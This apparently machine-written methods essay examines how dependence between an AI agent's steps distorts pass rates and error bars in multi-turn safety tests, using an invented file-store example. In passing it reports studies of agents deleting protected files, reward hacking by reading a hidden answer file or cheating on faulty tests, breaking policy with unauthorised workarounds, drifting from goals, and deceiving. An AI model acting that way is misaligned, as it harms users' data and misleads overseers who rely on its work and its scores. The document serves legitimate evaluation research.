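# Dependence between steps in multi-turn agent safety tests and its effect on statistical inference

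## Steps, episodes and the assumption of independence

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It reads files, sends messages or runs code, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Safety tests put an agent in a simulated workplace, give it a job that takes many actions, and check whether it breaks a rule, for instance by deleting protected data or sending confidential documents to an outsider. The result is usually a pass rate, sometimes with an error bar. The simplest formula for that error bar suits tests in which a model answers a long list of unrelated questions. In an agent test, earlier actions affect later ones. A file the agent deletes is gone at the next step, and a mistaken assumption stays in the record the agent works from. Statisticians call this dependence. It can make a pass rate look more precise than it is, and it can mean that the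 pass rate no longer reflects the risk people want to know about.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, gives outside testers detailed advice on automated tests of language models but excludes agentic tests because they raise further methodological questions. Its examples of these questions are agent reliability, the design of the software around the model, and the set-up of the isolated test environment, but they do not include dependence between steps.

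### The parts of a safety test

Suppose an agent with access to a company's shared file store is told to free up space but to leave alone every file on a keep list. Its first eleven commands are harmless. It views the top folder, opens the keep list, sorts files by size and deletes some temporary ones. It then reaches a folder of old backups, treats the contents as duplicates, and deletes a file on the keep list with its twelfth command. The next four commands delete four more listed files from the same folder. The agent then removes some empty folders and, after its twentieth command, reports that the job is done.

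A *step* is one action by the agent together with the observation that follows it, such as a command and its reply. In a conversation, a step is one turn. An *episode* is the complete run from the first instruction to the stop, and a *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of its steps. The *scenario* is the task, the tools and the starting contents of the file store. A tester can restore the starting state and run the same scenario again to get another episode, which may go differently because language models normally sample their output at random. A *violation* is a step that breaks the safety rule under test, so the episode in the file store contains five violations.

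Other writers use different terms for these parts. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scenario a task, the run a trial and the trajectory a transcript. It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

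A program, another language model or a person then scores the episode. For scoring by program, *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a triple, σ = ⟨g, s₀, V⟩, where g is the violation the test looks for, s₀ is the starting state, and V is a script that checks whether the violation took place. Running the agent produces a trajectory τ and a final state s_T, and the score is y = V(τ, s_T), which is 1 for a confirmed violation and 0 otherwise. In the file store, g would be the loss of a listed record, and V could check whether the listed files are still there at the end. The script relies on the final state wherever it can, because a tool call shows what the agent attempted, which is not always what happened. If the final state is not enough, it uses the log of tool calls, and it uses the agent's words only when they are themselves the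 harm, such as a password in a reply.

A score of this form is 1 whether an episode contains one deletion or five. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates test scenarios automatically, also gives one verdict per episode, but it uses a language model (GPT-5.4) as the judge. Other tests score each step, which changes what the pass rate means.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) is a working test close to the file-store example. It has mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three Google office services, including the Drive file store, and 44 tasks, of which 24 test safety. One kind of violation it tests for is bulk deletion without checking whether the items are protected. A program compares the databases before and after each run and gives a score between −1 and 1, with negative scores for harmful actions that the agent cannot undo. Each task ran five times under each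 condition. The unsafe action rate, which is the share of safety runs with a score below zero, ranged from 7% to 33% for agents with full instructions for the tools.

Without those instructions, the same rate was only 0 to 4% on the common test software, but the agents also completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks, and many runs ended within three steps. These agents were harmless mainly because they did very little, so a pass rate should be reported with a measure of how much of the work was completed.

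Episodes have also grown longer. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG2* (2026) compares collections of trajectories used to test safety monitors. The older collections average between 1.5 and 7 tool calls per trajectory. The laboratory's own ATBench-Pro, with 1,000 synthetic trajectories, averages about 49 and is built around workflows in which the safety of an action depends on what happened earlier. A tester who ignores dependence between calls can make a much larger error with 49 calls per episode than with two.

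### Where independence enters a score

Two events are independent if the chance of both happening is the product of their separate chances, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Learning that one has happened then does not change the chance of the other. Successive coin tosses are independent, but steps 12 and 13 in the file store are not, because anyone who saw the agent delete a protected file at step 12 would expect another unsafe action at step 13.

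The assumption enters most visibly through the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate would vary if someone repeated the test. Let p be the share of n observations that pass. A single observation, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1−p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, where covariance measures how far two observations move together. Independence sets every covariance to zero. The sum then has variance np(1−p), the average has variance p(1−p)/n, and the standard error is

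SE = √(p(1−p)/n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for tests made up of separate questions, assuming the questions are drawn independently from a much larger unseen pool. A model that answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Miller notes that the formula fails if a tester puts each of N questions to the model K times and pools the results as KN observations, because answers to the same question share its difficulty and so are not independent. The same problem arises with four runs of one agent scenario, or with twenty steps of one episode. The formula leaves out the covariance between each pair of steps, and twenty steps form 190 pairs, so even small positive covariances add up.

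A *naive pass rate* is the share of steps or runs that the check marks as safe, with an error bar calculated as if those steps or runs were independent.

Testers may also assume independence when they calculate the risk for a whole episode by multiplying per-step probabilities. If every step has the same probability q of being a violation, and steps are independent, an episode of n steps has no violations with probability (1−q)ⁿ. For an assumed q of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one violation is 0.7% over 7 steps and 4.8% over 49. The exact expression is also a product, but each factor after the first is the chance that a step is safe given that all earlier steps were safe. Independence allows the tester to drop these conditions. They matter in the file store, because an agent that has passed the old backups without touching them is much more likely to stay safe than one that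 has just begun to delete them.

People also multiply probabilities across runs. For an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, Anthropic's guide calculates the chance of three successes in a row as 0.75³, or about 42%. This is correct for one task with a fixed success rate of 75%, but not for a set of tasks whose success rates average 75%, with some near 90% and others near 50%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the best direct measurement of how wrong multiplied reliabilities can be, although it studies several agents in a pipeline rather than the steps of one agent. It describes the independence assumption behind the multiplication as "routinely stated and rarely tested", and tests it on 18,000 missions in which one agent hands work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least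 one failed.

Multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent can overstate or understate safety, depending on which probability is being calculated. If two components fail with chances q₁ and q₂, and their failures have covariance c, the chance that both fail is q₁q₂ + c and the chance that both succeed is (1−q₁)(1−q₂) + c. A positive c therefore makes both outcomes more likely than independence implies. Assuming independence then overstates the safety of using a second agent to catch the first agent's mistakes, which is the danger that Bhardwaj and colleagues stress. When step pass rates are multiplied to find the chance of a clean episode, the result tends to be too low.

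The statistical models that psychologists developed for exams also make this assumption, though less obviously. These models infer an underlying trait, such as ability, from answers to many items. They usually require local independence, which means that answers to different items are unrelated once the trait is fixed. An evaluator who feeds every step of an episode into such a model as a separate item assumes that the agent's general tendency to behave safely explains everything the steps have in common. However, the five deletions in the file store may also be related because they involve the same folder.

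### Wrong quantity, wrong uncertainty

Ignoring dependence can lead an analyst to estimate the wrong quantity, or to estimate the right quantity but misstate its uncertainty. These two mistakes need different remedies.

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a score is meant to estimate the *estimand*. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the idea from clinical trial guidelines to machine learning. In their scheme, before computing anything, an evaluator specifies what to measure, over which population, how to obtain and handle the data, and how to combine the measurements into one figure. The evaluator then computes the estimate and, separately, an estimate of its uncertainty.

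How often the file-store agent deletes protected files could mean the share of steps that are violations, the share of episodes with at least one violation, or the share of scenarios in which a violation ever occurs. All three figures come from the same logs, but they can differ widely. An unsafe rate also needs a stated turn limit to be well defined. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4% when the limit went from four turns to ten.

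In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend step-level rates for finding faults and for enforcing rules that must hold at every moment. They prefer episode-level rates for release decisions, because harm usually comes from a whole episode, such as a completed workflow. They warn that agents on long tasks can look safe on average and still produce rare, catastrophic chains of actions. Both rates are valid, but reporting the share of bad steps misleads readers who take it for the share of bad episodes.

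Dependence between steps distorts the error bar on the step-level average, but it does not bias the average itself. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, however strongly dependent the observations are. If the tester wants the step pass rate, and the scenarios are a fair sample, the figure is sound even for an agent whose violations all come in bursts.

*ClawsBench* shows the size of the problem in a real safety test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 23% of about 120 runs. The naive formula would give a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 31%, but Li and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead of single runs and report 8% to 40%. Miller found clustered standard errors about three times as large as naive ones on a reading test with several questions per passage, though that test did not involve agents.

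Some recent papers on agents explicitly guard against treating correlated observations as independent. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) resamples entire trajectories because steps within a trajectory are correlated. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), which covers attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads, objects to running four models on three tasks and reporting twelve observations, because the four runs of a task share its structure. It proposes requiring authors to name the unit they treat as independent.

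An error bar can also be too wide for the intended estimand. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates are close, but the second needs a wider interval to account for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. The usual formula is appropriate for the second estimate and overstates the uncertainty of the first. An agent tester must likewise choose whether to estimate performance on these 50 scenarios or on all scenarios like them.

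More data helps with only one of the two mistakes. Additional independent scenarios narrow a correctly calculated error bar, but they cannot turn a rate per step into a rate per episode. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a version of this for pipelines. If a tester fits a wrong model of how the components depend on each other, the gap between the model's estimate and the true reliability stays the same size as the sample size n grows, while the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Eventually the interval no longer contains the true reliability, and the tester cannot detect this from the interval alone.

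### An invented test

The following invented example lets readers compare methods on the same numbers. Its layout is tidier than that of any real test. It has 50 file-store scenarios. The agent runs each scenario 4 times, and every episode lasts exactly 20 steps. An error-free check marks each step as safe or as a violation.

| Level | Total | Containing at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 50 | 2 |
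| Episodes (4 per scenario) | 200 | 8 |
| Steps (20 per episode) | 4,000 | 40 |

Of the 4,000 steps, 3,960 are safe, so the step pass rate is 99%. The 40 violations occur in 8 episodes, at steps 12 to 16 of each, as in the episode with the old backups. These 8 episodes are all the runs of 2 scenarios, and the other 48 scenarios have no violations. The step pass rate would still be 99% if there were one violation in each of 40 episodes, all from different scenarios.

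## How an early step changes later ones

### The probability of a trajectory

Let aₜ be the agent's action at step t, oₜ the observation that follows it, and hₜ the history, meaning the instructions and every action and observation before step t. In a given scenario, a trajectory τ has probability

P(τ) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | hₜ) × P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ),

where the vertical bar means "given" and the product runs over all steps. The first factor is the agent's choice of action. The second covers everything that responds to the action, such as the file store, the tools and a simulated user. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however the steps depend on each other.

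An analyst who assumes independence drops the history hₜ from every factor. In the invented test, the same 8 of the 200 episodes have a violation at every step from 12 to 16, so each of those five steps has a violation rate of 4% and the other fifteen have a rate of zero. Multiplying the five pass rates gives 0.96⁵, or 81.5%, as the chance of a clean episode. This implies that 18.5% of episodes contain a violation, but only 4% do. If the analyst keeps the history, an episode that has been clean so far can have its first violation only at step 12, so the chance of a clean episode is 96%.

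The same analyst badly underestimates how often long runs of violations occur. If the steps were independent, five violations in a row would have probability 0.04⁵, or about one episode in ten million. In the test, this happens in 8 of 200 episodes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start with the same simplifying assumption. Under this assumption, a model that gets 99% of steps right and never corrects a mistake has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. They use the calculation only as an illustration, and their experiments contradict the assumption.

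A compromise is to summarize the history. *SafetyDrift* (2026) assigns each moment of an episode to a risk state and assumes the next state depends only on the current one, which makes the episode a Markov chain. In 357 recorded runs on 40 tasks, agents that reached even a mild risk state in communication tasks had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks the chance stayed below 5% from every state, so a single set of transition rates for all tasks would have been wrong for both groups.

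### Where the dependence comes from

The simplest way an early step affects later ones is by making a lasting change to the environment. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated hedge fund. The agent had to minimise emissions for a time and then return to maximising profit. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, ran the first part and strayed from the goal, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Their new purchases were correct, but the score covered the whole portfolio, including the inherited stocks.

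Scoring rules can also create dependence. If a scorer marks every step after a deletion as unsafe because the data are still missing, the labels will be correlated even if every later action is safe. *MobileGrail* (2026), which covers agents that operate phone apps, avoids this by judging each action only on its own effects.

The agent's own output also makes later steps depend on earlier ones, because a language model reads the history as text each time it chooses an action. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of conversations about mathematics problems, models recovered part of their lost accuracy when the researchers removed the models' past replies from the context. A detail that a model invented in one turn could persist through several later turns and lead to a wrong answer.

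Other parties react to the agent too. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) paired agents with simulated users on tasks that no agent could complete within the rules. The violation rate was 41.7% when the user asked for the basis of each action and 65.3% when the user placed their trust in the agent. The user's replies depend on what the agent has just done, and they become part of the history the agent sees when it makes its next choice.

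A stopping rule determines which steps happen, so any accuracy figure for late steps describes only the runs that reached them. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. Of the 105 runs they logged with one provider, 21 ended with the right answer, 13 with a wrong one and 71 with none. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls. The reported success rate of 62% covers only the 34 runs that produced an answer. Over all 105 runs it would be 20%, though some of the unfinished ones were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

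In a safety test, stopping at the first violation would have a similar effect. The invented test would then contain 3,936 steps and 8 violations, and the step pass rate would rise from 99.0% to 99.8% even though the agent had not changed.

Finally, all steps of an episode share the same scenario, including its instructions. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* also compared two conditions in which agents worked without a user and only the prompt differed. In open-weight models, a prompt that encouraged persistence raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8%. Such a prompt is in the context at every step, so it can make violations cluster in the same episodes even if no violation leads to another.

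### Carry-over, common cause and selection

These sources produce correlation in three ways. In *carry-over*, one step changes what happens at the next. With a *common cause*, something about the scenario affects both steps. In *selection*, a step occurs, or enters the data, only if earlier steps went a certain way.

The 200 episodes of the invented test contain 3,800 pairs of consecutive steps.

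| Previous step | Pairs | Next step is a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Safe | 3,760 | 8 | 0.2% |

The overall violation rate is 1%, so a violation is 80 times as likely as average at the step right after another violation. The same table could have arisen in any of the three ways, so it is not enough to conclude that the agent's first deletion leads it to make more.

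Under carry-over, the agent deletes one old backup, notes that the folder holds duplicates, and relies on that note for the next four files. If something had stopped the first deletion, the agent would have checked the other four. Under a common cause, the file names are misleading, and the agent would misjudge each of the five files even if it met them in separate episodes. Under selection, the agent judges each file independently but leaves the folder as soon as it recognises one from the keep list. It therefore reaches the next protected file only if it deleted the previous one, so later violations can occur only in episodes that already contain one.

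A closer look at the logs does not settle the matter. All four runs of each affected scenario go wrong at the same step, so the scenario must play some part, but it may only prompt the first deletion. Within those two scenarios, the violation rate is still 80% after a violation and 7% after a safe step (8 of 112). Step 12 is never safe in any run of either scenario, so we can't tell from the logs what would have happened at step 13 if it had been.

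Experiments can distinguish between carry-over, a common cause and selection. The tester can change the agent's recorded action at step 12, leave everything else unchanged, and let the agent continue. If step 13 changes, there is carry-over. To look for a common cause, the tester can present each file in a new episode and see whether the agent still deletes it. To remove selection, the tester can present the second file regardless of what the agent did with the first.

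In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) report a real case of the same ambiguity. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Three models each played 20 runs of ten Wordle games, with the earlier games kept in context and the answer stored in a file that the agent could find. Once a model had read the file, it almost always read it again, at a rate far above the overall rate. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" and take the repetition as a sign of deliberate exploitation. However, the same conditional rate could arise because an agent that has found the file knows where to look next time, or because some runs were more prone to cheating from the start.

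### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on carry-over, although it measures arithmetic rather than safety. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell. This decline reflects new mistakes and not just old ones passed along, because a turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

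To find out why accuracy declined over turns, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The task, turn and length stayed the same, so the explanation for this further drop is carry-over from earlier errors, which they call self-conditioning. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse as the researchers added errors.

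Enabling thinking, which makes a model reason in writing before it answers, helped Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Limiting the history to the most recent turns helped Gemma3 12B, a model without thinking, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did.

A shorter context suits this task because each turn requires only the latest total. The file-store agent, by contrast, needs the keep list it opened near the start, and would become more dangerous if that list were dropped from its context. Pai and Xian found that removing a model's own earlier reasoning from its context made its success rate fall sharply on the same input. A model's past output can therefore mislead it or help it, and a tester has to measure which happens.

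Evidence from more realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They had no runs with altered histories for comparison, so some agents may have repeated a mistake because they could not do the task. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a more controlled method on conversations. It changes one of the model's replies at a time and replays the user's recorded messages, so any later change must come from the edited reply.

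*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tests agents on long professional tasks, again without a safety element. It divides 97 biological data analyses into 662 subtasks, many of which use the results of earlier ones. The agent receives the subtasks one at a time in a single session, and each subtask is scored from 0 to 1. Shaked and Nagisetty tested 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Without feedback, every combination's score fell by between 0.06 and 0.12 by the second turn, and scores on later turns stayed below the first in all but one case. Every combination also scored lower on subtasks that built on earlier answers than on those that did not.

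Selection cannot explain these declines, because every agent moves on to the next subtask regardless of its answer. Carry-over is likely, since a wrong list of genes at one turn can spoil a sound analysis at the next. But the subtasks come in a fixed order, and those that depend on others may also be harder in themselves. If the benchmark gave some agents the correct earlier results and left others with their own, the difference in scores would measure carry-over directly. A version with feedback and up to three attempts raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13, but it also gave agents more chances at the current subtask.

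If lasting changes to the environment matter, early steps should predict the outcome better in tasks where actions have permanent effects. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this by asking agents to state their confidence at every step. They measured how well confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with the AUROC, which is the chance that a random successful run has higher confidence than a random failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On web research tasks, where the agent only searches and reads, no signal they tried averaged an AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, although confidence reached 0.85 at the end. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, which set them back little. On the research benchmark BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch.

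Coding agents create files and alter code, so their earlier commands constrain later ones. GLM-4.7's mid-run values were 0.66 to 0.72 on coding tasks and 0.56 to 0.62 on research tasks. Agents also switched direction less often when coding. The researchers describe this as consistent with path dependence, and the evidence doesn't justify a stronger claim. Coding and research tasks differ in many ways, and an agent may be less confident halfway through because the task is hard, which would be a common cause. The comparison suggests that findings from read-only tasks will understate dependence in a test like the file store.

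### When the later step breaks a rule

Evidence on safety violations is more limited. In the controlled experiments from 2026, the earlier behaviour is a correct decision, another agent's conduct, or a history that researchers wrote. The researchers do not undo a violation that an agent has just committed in a live episode to see whether the next one still happens.

The best of these experiments comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. They tested small models that decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file or paying a refund. Each episode was a queue of ten items, handled one at a time. The seventh was always off limits, for instance a file under an active legal hold. The third was an ordinary file in one version of the queue and a look-alike in the other, meaning a file whose legal hold had been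 lifted, so the agent was allowed to delete it. The two versions were otherwise identical, and the agent reached the seventh item whatever it had done before, so neither a common cause nor selection could produce a difference in how it handled that item.

In the most affected model, Nemotron-3.5, violations rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 episodes when the earlier item was a look-alike. In Qwen3.5-9B, they rose from 1 to 45 in 192 episodes. Violations rose in all 13 models, although in two of them the increase was small enough to be due to chance. When Tian and colleagues edited the record so that the agent appeared to have skipped the look-alike, the agent became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested this way.

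Here the step that leads to the violation is itself safe, so a table of violations that follow violations, like the one for the invented test, would not show this dependence. The pass rate can also be too high. A tester who checked Nemotron-3.5 with only ordinary items beforehand would report that 94.5% of episodes were safe, but after one correct deletion of a look-alike, only 47.1% were. These numbers come from small models with thinking switched off, and each model's result is from the sampling settings that gave the largest effect. In further tests, the effect also appeared in some models with thinking on.

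Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, comes closer to testing whether one violation leads to another. Agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some first saw a record of a teammate cheating and the system accepting the work, while others saw an empty record. All then received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. On the new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the conversation remaining in context.

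This experiment does not separate the effect of seeing a cheat from the effect of committing one, because nearly every agent that sees an accepted cheat copies it (94% in Vaid's experiment with teams). In another comparison, 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt, and all 84 copied the same cheat presented as a teammate's. The effect also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

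Models differ just as much in Rodríguez Salgado (2026), *History Anchors*. Seventeen models read a short account of three harmful actions they had supposedly taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper, and chose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. Under a neutral prompt, the rate of unsafe choices ranged from 0% to 76% across models. The study did not test a harmless history under this prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 76% was due to the past actions. It did vary the history under a different prompt, and most models chose unsafe options far more often as harmful past actions replaced harmless ones. Each test was a single choice with reasoning disabled, so the results cannot show whether an agent would continue after seeing the consequences.

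Thinking is a less reliable remedy in the hedge-fund simulation than in the arithmetic task. Menon and colleagues let newer models take over the simulation after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal under pressure. On their own, the newer models had shown almost no drift over 30 steps. After the takeover, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Models with thinking drifted less, but the thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal and still had difficulty acting on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. A model that passes every episode it starts may therefore still fail when it takes over one that has already gone wrong.

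## Turning a trajectory into a safety verdict

In the file-store episode, 15 of the 20 steps are safe and the other five delete listed files. A tester who scores each step can report a 75% pass rate for this run, but a tester who checks whether the agent ever broke the rule has to fail it. Both verdicts are consistent with the log because the two scoring rules measure different aspects of risk.

### Six scoring rules

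An episode has steps 1 to n. Let vₜ be 1 if step t is a violation and 0 if it is safe, and let wₜ be its severity on a scale the tester chooses, with 0 for a safe step. Let N be the number of opportunities, or moments when the agent could have broken the rule, and let d be 1 if the agent completes its task and 0 otherwise. As before, s_T is the final state, and V is a script that returns 1 if it finds a violation.

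| Rule | Score for one episode | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safe steps | 1 − (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n | How much of what the agent does complies with the rule? |
| Any violation | max(v₁, …, vₙ) | Did the agent ever break the rule? |
| Final state only | V(s_T) | What damage remains when the agent stops? |
| Worst severity | max(w₁, …, wₙ) | How serious was the worst violation? |
| Violations per opportunity | (v₁ + … + vₙ)/N | When the agent could break the rule, how often did it? |
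| Safe success | d × (1 − max(v₁, …, vₙ)) | Did the agent finish the job without breaking the rule? |

In the invented test, the step pass rate is 99%, and the any-violation rule marks 4% of episodes as unsafe. A final-state check also marks 4% as unsafe if the agent never restores a file. If the agent restored all five missing files before stopping, the check would pass the episode, even though the files would have been unavailable to anyone who needed them in the meantime. If the agent finishes the job in all 200 episodes, its safe success rate is 96%.

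Calculating the failure rate per opportunity also requires counting the steps that gave the agent a chance to delete a listed file. If only 200 of the 4,000 steps did, the rate would be 40/200, or 20%, even though the agent passed 99% of all steps.

The any-violation rule treats the loss of a draft memo the same as the loss of a customer database. Scoring a trajectory by its most severe violation distinguishes the two, but gives one lost database the same score as five. A tester can instead add up the severities. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in HarnessAudit, a framework for auditing agents and teams of agents. They subtract severity-weighted violations from a perfect score of 1, separately for tool use, resource access and information flow, and average the three results. They then multiply this adherence score by a second score, which weights task completion at 70%, the validity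 of the agent's actions at 15% and its stability under disturbances at 15%.

Liu and colleagues call the adherence score a safety gate, but a run with violations can still score high. A run with an adherence of 0.9 and perfect marks for everything else scores 0.9, the same as a run with no violations and 0.9 for the rest. Under the safe success rule, the run with a violation scores zero. The graded score is useful for comparing systems that all break some rules, but is a poor fit for a rule the agent must never break.

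Safe success deals with the inactive agents in *ClawsBench*, which would score close to zero. But it gives an agent that fails harmlessly the same zero as one that destroys data, so it cannot replace a measure of risk. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting all four combinations of safe or unsafe with successful or failed, as *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) does for simulated robots. On the harder of its two sets of household tasks, 29% to 42% of each control model's runs broke at least one safety rule, and some of those runs counted as successes.

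### What a step rate says about episodes

Suppose a developer publishes only the share of steps that are violations, and a reader wants the share of episodes with at least one. Let pₜ be the chance that step t is a violation. Whatever the dependence between steps,

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one violation) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The lower bound holds because every episode with a violation at step t is unsafe. The upper bound holds because every unsafe episode has at least one violation, so the expected number of violations, which is the sum of the pₜ, is at least the chance that an episode is unsafe.

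The largest pₜ is at least the average step rate p, and the pₜ sum to np. If the reader knows only p and n, the share of unsafe episodes can be anywhere from p to np, or from p to 1 if np exceeds 1. With an average step rate of 1% and 20 steps, between 1% and 20% of episodes could be unsafe.

The position within this range depends on how tightly the violations cluster. If m is the average number of violations in an unsafe episode, then

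P(at least one violation) = np/m.

The 40 violations of the invented test could fall in several ways, all with a step pass rate of 99%.

| Arrangement | Violations per unsafe episode | Unsafe episodes out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of an unsafe episode is a violation | 20 | 2 | 1% |
| The invented test | 5 | 8 | 4% |
| Independent steps with equal risk (expected) | 1.1 | about 36 | 18.2% |
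| Never more than one violation per episode | 1 | 40 | 20% |

The row for independent steps comes from the formula 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, here 1 − 0.99²⁰. The result far exceeds the actual share, as did the 18.5% in the previous section, which used the separate rates for steps 12 to 16. Someone who sees only "99% safe" cannot tell which row applies.

Knowing the violation rate at each step narrows the range a little. Steps 12 to 16 each have a violation rate of 4%, so at least 4% of episodes must be unsafe, and the upper bound stays at 20%. The actual share is 4%, the lower bound, because the same eight episodes have violations at all five steps.

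Real agents can also break a rule several times in one run. In Huang and colleagues' harder tasks, when a robot broke a rule against collisions or unwanted contact, it did so 3.1 to 4.5 times on average, depending on the control model. These robots were mechanical arms, where one bad grip can cause a series of knocks, so the numbers may not carry over to agents that use software.

Assuming independence can also understate the risk when violations are spread more evenly across episodes than chance would make them. For example, an agent might copy a password into the closing report of every 20-step episode and do nothing else wrong. Its step pass rate would be 95%, and the formula would predict that 64% of episodes are unsafe, although all of them are.

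The formula 1 − (1−p)ⁿ can overstate the episode risk much more than it can understate it. At low step rates it can overstate the risk almost n-fold, which happens when every step of an unsafe episode is a violation. The true risk is at most 1.6 times what the formula gives, because the formula always gives at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the upper bound (np, capped at 1). A tester who has only a step rate and wants a cautious figure can use this bound. It requires no assumption about dependence, and when np is small it is barely higher than the formula's result.

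This limit applies only to episodes of the same length and kind as those used to measure the step rate p. It does not cover harder episodes if p was measured under easy conditions, such as the queues without a look-alike file in the experiment by Tian and colleagues.

### The same formula across tasks

People also apply 1 − (1−p)ⁿ to whole tasks. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, tested a personal agent that runs on the user's machine and has access to files, a command line and web search. They judged 34 complete trajectories and found about 59% safe. To show why a modest failure rate matters for an agent that works all day, they calculate that if each of 50 independent tasks has a 5% chance of an unsafe outcome, the chance of at least one exceeds 92%.

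The paper states the independence assumption openly and its arithmetic is right, but its own results cast doubt on equal risk. The agent was safe in every case meant to provoke invented facts and in none of the cases with ambiguous instructions. If tasks are independent but their risks differ, the formula underestimates the chance of at least one unsafe outcome. For example, five tasks with a 50% risk and 45 with none also average 5%, but that chance is then 97%.

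If tasks are dependent, the share of users who see an unsafe outcome can be much lower than 92%. If the 5% average came from one installation in twenty on which every task goes wrong, only 5% of users would ever see an unsafe outcome, though each of them would see fifty. Tasks on a personal agent could be linked by things they share, such as the agent's stored memory. Hu and colleagues found that a note in that memory to put honesty before finishing the task substantially reduced one kind of deception. A bad note could presumably affect many tasks in the same way. It is reasonable to conclude that such agents must be very reliable, but the 92% figure assumes that tasks are independent, which the audit did not test.

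### Looking only at the end

τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, uses a final-state check. It compares the database after the conversation with the state that a correct agent would have left.

*Soteria* (2026) describes an airline run that earned full credit under this rule because it ended with the expected cancellations. A customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it qualify for cancellation, a workaround the policy does not permit, and then cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. Across the 50 airline tasks, the same agent committed 29 violations. By the bounds above, these could affect as many as 29 tasks or far fewer, so the count does not give a rate of unsafe episodes.

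Rules about process are common in this benchmark. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and classifies 29 as dependent on the conversation or an earlier lookup. It uses this count to criticise safeguards that inspect only the details of a single tool call. A final-state check presumably also misses violations of many of these requirements, because a lookup doesn't change the database.

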